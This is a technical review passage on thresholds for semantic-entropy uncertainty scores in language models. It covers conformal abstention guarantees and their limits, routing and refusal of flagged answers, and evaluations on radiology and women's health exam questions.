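A threshold chosen on one kind of question can miss its target on another. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* chose thresholds on 500 questions so that each score would catch a given share of errors, then measured the share caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the average gap between the two shares for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points:

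| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | Threshold from Google searches | Threshold from math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 4.7 | 6.2 | 17.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| EigenScore | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

Semantic entropy was among the steadiest of the 19 scores, but this test measures only the share of errors caught. In the worked example, that share is 70% for both models, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 41% for one model to 10% for the other.

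Earlier chat messages and typos in the prompt had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to answer confidently made many of them worse at detecting errors. Changing the system prompt is therefore as good a reason to recheck the threshold as changing the model.

Villani and colleagues claim that their Calibrated Entropy Score can be compared across models and tasks without setting a new threshold. The score puts token entropies on a common scale from 0 to 1, but the same value can correspond to different chances of error when one model is wrong more often than another. Their AUROCs cannot show whether one threshold works across models and tasks, because AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

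### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose that 99 calibration questions and one new question come from the same source, and that all their scores differ. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. If the system answers only when the new score is no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score, it will answer 90% of the time.

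This works for any model and any score, even a useless one, because it guarantees only how often the system answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, add a lower bound on accuracy among the answers given:

P(right, given an answer) ≥ [r / (a + 1/(n + 1))] × c/n

Here a is the target share of questions answered, r is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold, n is the number of calibration questions and c is the number answered correctly. With the worked example as calibration data, a is 0.66, r is about 0.75 and c/n is 0.8. The resulting bound is 90.8%, just below the observed 90.9%.

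The formula treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. If the model got 80 of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, so a bound from a small calibration set is less certain than it looks.

The proof also requires all scores to differ, but discrete semantic entropy gives many answers a score of exactly 0. If half of all answers score 0, a system meant to answer 30% of questions has to answer at least 50% or none. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties, but the system then chooses among tied answers at random.

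Other conformal methods limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. In the worked example, this share is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%, although 9% of the answers shown are wrong. A system that answered only 60 questions, all of them wrongly, would also meet a 6% limit. Xu and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the share of given answers that are wrong. Even with such a guarantee, accuracy may not be high. Their method averaged 75.0% accuracy over six datasets.

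All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and new questions together would not change their joint distribution. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), which uses a form of semantic entropy to decide whether to answer, also assumes this. The assumption can fail when users ask about new topics or a developer updates the model. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies only on average. A system that is wrong on 5% of routine answers and 45% of difficult ones meets a 9% limit if one answer in ten is difficult.

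Breaking the assumption does not always cause a large failure. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, applied omission-detection thresholds from one dataset to another. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. However, the original thresholds had left a wide safety margin, and the paper still recommends recalibrating for a new domain.

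Results were worse in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which filters the claims in generated answers. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that met the factuality standard could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) lists conformal methods for changing data, including weighted and adaptive ones.

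### What to do with a flagged answer

Liang and colleagues name four responses to uncertainty: abstaining, revising the answer against its context, asking for clarification and reviewing the reasoning. A system can also show a warning, retrieve a source, or pass the question to a larger model or a person. The system cannot determine from a high score alone which of these would help.

Refusal has the most direct evidence, because researchers can measure its effect by removing answers from a finished test. A warning keeps the right answers available, but its value depends on how people respond. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy, although the model alone reached 90%. The trial did not test uncertainty warnings,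 but it gives reason to doubt that physicians would use them well.

Retrieving a source makes sense when the model lacks a fact, and accuracy rose sharply when Kossen and colleagues supplied passages containing the answers. But a retrieved passage can reduce disagreement among sampled answers even if it is irrelevant or false, so answers based on retrieved text need a separate threshold.

Asking for clarification helps when the question is vague, as in the medical experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues. But semantic entropy is poor at detecting vague questions, so a system needs another signal to decide when to ask.

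*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tests whether semantic entropy can be used to decide when a small model should pass a question to one about 12 times as large. On grade-school math problems, semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Sending the larger model the questions with the highest entropy gave up to nine points more accuracy than sending it the same number at random.

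On PopQA, escalation was the wrong response because both models lacked the facts. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations did as well as semantic entropy. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any score with a simple measure of question difficulty.

Sampling can also cancel the savings. If the small model gives k samples per question, the system passes on a share r of questions, and one large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model answer, then routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

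γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples per question and 30% of questions passed to the larger model, routing is cheaper than always using the larger model only if the larger model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer (γ > 14.3). If it costs 12 times as much, routing costs as much as 13.6 small-model answers per question, compared with 12 for always using the larger model.

When a person checks the flagged answers, the number they must read for each error depends on the model's error rate. In the worked example, the reviewer reads 2.4 flagged answers per error with the weaker model and 9.6 with the stronger one. Review helps only if the reviewer can recognize the error.

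### Tests on medical questions

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested refusal on 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1. The researchers marked a separate low-temperature answer and withheld it if the entropy exceeded a cut-off. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

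| Model and cut-off | Questions answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 706 | 51.7% | 341 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 170 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 79 | 110 |
| GPT-4.1, none | 706 | 54.8% | 319 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 248 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 158 | 46 |

(The paper prints 62.9% instead of 65.9%, and 63.8% instead of 68.3%, but its own subgroup results give the higher figures.)

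Lowering GPT-4o's cut-off from 0.6 to 0.3 withheld 91 more wrong answers and 74 more right ones. A cut-off of 0.3 withheld 53% of GPT-4o's answers but only 29% of GPT-4.1's, and Wienholt and colleagues advise calibrating it for each model. They use base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 equals 0.69 nats. This cut-off is lenient enough to pass a question on which nine samples give one answer and six give another, which scores 0.29.

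Much of the gain came from withholding answers to one type of question. On the 500 questions from a public benchmark, the stricter cut-off raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59.0% to 79.0%. It withheld answers to 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, on which the model was right only 13.6% of the time. Withholding answers to all 125 would have given 74.1% accuracy on the other 375 questions, without any extra samples.

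The filter also let through mostly wrong answers to the abnormality questions, 7 of 11 for GPT-4o and 28 of 31 for GPT-4.1. Wienholt and colleagues conclude that a radiologist must verify the output in safety-critical uses. They consider their results a best case because someone had already selected the relevant image from each scan, and they call for trials in clinical practice.

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,644 questions from the UK membership exams for obstetricians and gynaecologists. It answered about half correctly. Semantic entropy from ten samples had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity.

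Three specialists then checked the answers to 105 questions. They judged 90% of answers correct when all ten samples formed one cluster, but 11% when they formed two. These percentages imply that answering only in the one-cluster cases would have raised accuracy from 21% to 90%. The system would have shown 19 right answers and two wrong ones, and withheld the other 84, including three right ones.

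These results call for caution because the program clustered all the samples correctly on only 30% of the questions. The specialists' marks are also inconsistent. The paper compares the lowest-perplexity answer overall with the lowest-perplexity answer in the largest cluster. When there is only one cluster, these should be the same answer, yet the specialists' accuracy figures for them are 57% and 90%.

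### Retrieval systems and agents

In a retrieval system, the samples may agree because they all rely on the same document, so checking the answer against that document is more direct. *LatentAudit* (2026) uses a model's internal states to test whether the retrieved text supports an answer. Its AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.948 across several models and three question sets. Many of the answers it wrongly accepted were only partly supported by the source and shared much of its wording. Such a check also cannot detect errors in the source itself.

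*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic uncertainty to coordinate several agents, and concludes that its value depends on whether it can detect the task's main type of failure. If an agent chooses the same wrong tool in every sample, its disagreement score is low and the error goes undetected. According to the paper, future systems will probably also need factual checks, symbolic validation and human escalation.
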